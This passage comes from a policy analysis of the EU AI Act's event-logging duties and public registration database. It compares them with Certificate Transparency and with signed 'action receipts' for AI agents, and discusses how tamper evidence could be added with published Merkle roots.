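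| Monitor | Domain owners and the services they use | The provider, the deployer and, on request, an authority | Anyone, for the public part |
| Check on whoever keeps the record | Consistency proofs, several log operators, and removal from the browsers' lists | Fines, if somebody detects the falsification | The law and the courts |

The event logs have a similar weakness to action receipts signed by the agent operator, because the company whose conduct is in question keeps the record. But the law requires companies to keep event logs, which is not true of any agent log. A company that fails to keep them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, though for small companies the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

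The database comes closer to Certificate Transparency because public buyers enforce registration before any harm occurs. From December 2027, a city that wants to buy a system for screening welfare claims, for example, must look for it in the database. If the system is missing, the city must not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. Companies that sell such systems to governments therefore have a commercial reason to register. Private buyers have no such duty, so a company that sells only to them risks a fine for not registering but doesn't automatically lose customers.

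A seller could register the screening system as not high-risk, which would also exempt it from the logging duties. The city would find the entry and might buy the system. A competitor or campaign group could see the claimed exemption and complain to the authorities, but with the summary of reasons no longer included, it would have less information to support its complaint.

People affected by a system can also help find missing entries. Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, so the rejected applicant should know that AI was involved. She could then search the database for the system, much as the owner of shop.example searches for certificates. But she would need the system's name, and the Act requires the employer to tell her only that it used such a system.

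Readers can't check the database's history as they can a certificate log's. Providers have to keep their entries up to date, so new information replaces old. *Article 71*, in the amended text on the European Commission's website, requires public entries to be machine-readable and easy to navigate, but doesn't require the Commission to keep earlier versions or publish signed checkpoints. After a complaint, a provider might change a system's stated purpose from "ranks applicants" to "helps recruiters organise applications". As with the MCP Registry, a reader who had saved the old entry could not prove the copy was genuine.

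The Commission could fix this without a new law, because it sets the database's technical specifications. It could publish a signed checkpoint after every change and keep the names of the people who register systems out of the tree, so that it could still erase them.

Even with proofs, the database would not serve as an agent log. One entry covers a product that customers might run as a million agents. The entry doesn't record grants, commitments or actions, and it contains no signing key, so a supplier couldn't use it to check whose agent had placed an order.

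### Whether action receipts would satisfy Article 12

Developers of action receipts, such as Figuera, hope Article 12 will create demand for the receipts. For now, a claim that a format satisfies Article 12 rests on its developer's own reading of the law, and most agents will never fall under the article.

Suppose the manufacturer's ranking agent processes 200 applications and gives women lower scores. A log of Sello-style receipts would show 200 actions with the outcome "success" and only hashes of the applications and scores. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks to people's rights, which here would mean recording at least the scores and some information about the applications. Biometric systems also have to record the database searched and the people who checked the match, which the standard receipt leaves out.

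Counterparty receipts have a further limit, because there may be no counterparty. The agent reads and scores the applications inside one company, so no outside service can sign a receipt, and the system would still need to produce its own logs. Formats that can hold a whole session, such as Verifiable ACRs, come closer to what Article 12 requires.

An authority also couldn't read encrypted receipts if the owner had lost the key, unless services had encrypted them to a regulator's key too, as Figuera suggests.

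Receipts and public logs could still add tamper evidence, which the Act does not require. The manufacturer could keep its full event logs private, build a Merkle tree over each day's entries, and send the signed root to a public log run by someone else. At 500 bytes a day, six months of roots would need about 90 KB. An authority that later requested the logs could check them against the published roots and detect any entry changed since the day it was logged. As with any log, this check would miss entries that were false from the start and events that were never recorded.

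A provider that published roots would lose the ability to clean up its records before an inspection, and the Act gives it no credit for publishing them. But if a harmonised standard required published roots, a provider that followed it would gain the presumption of compliance.
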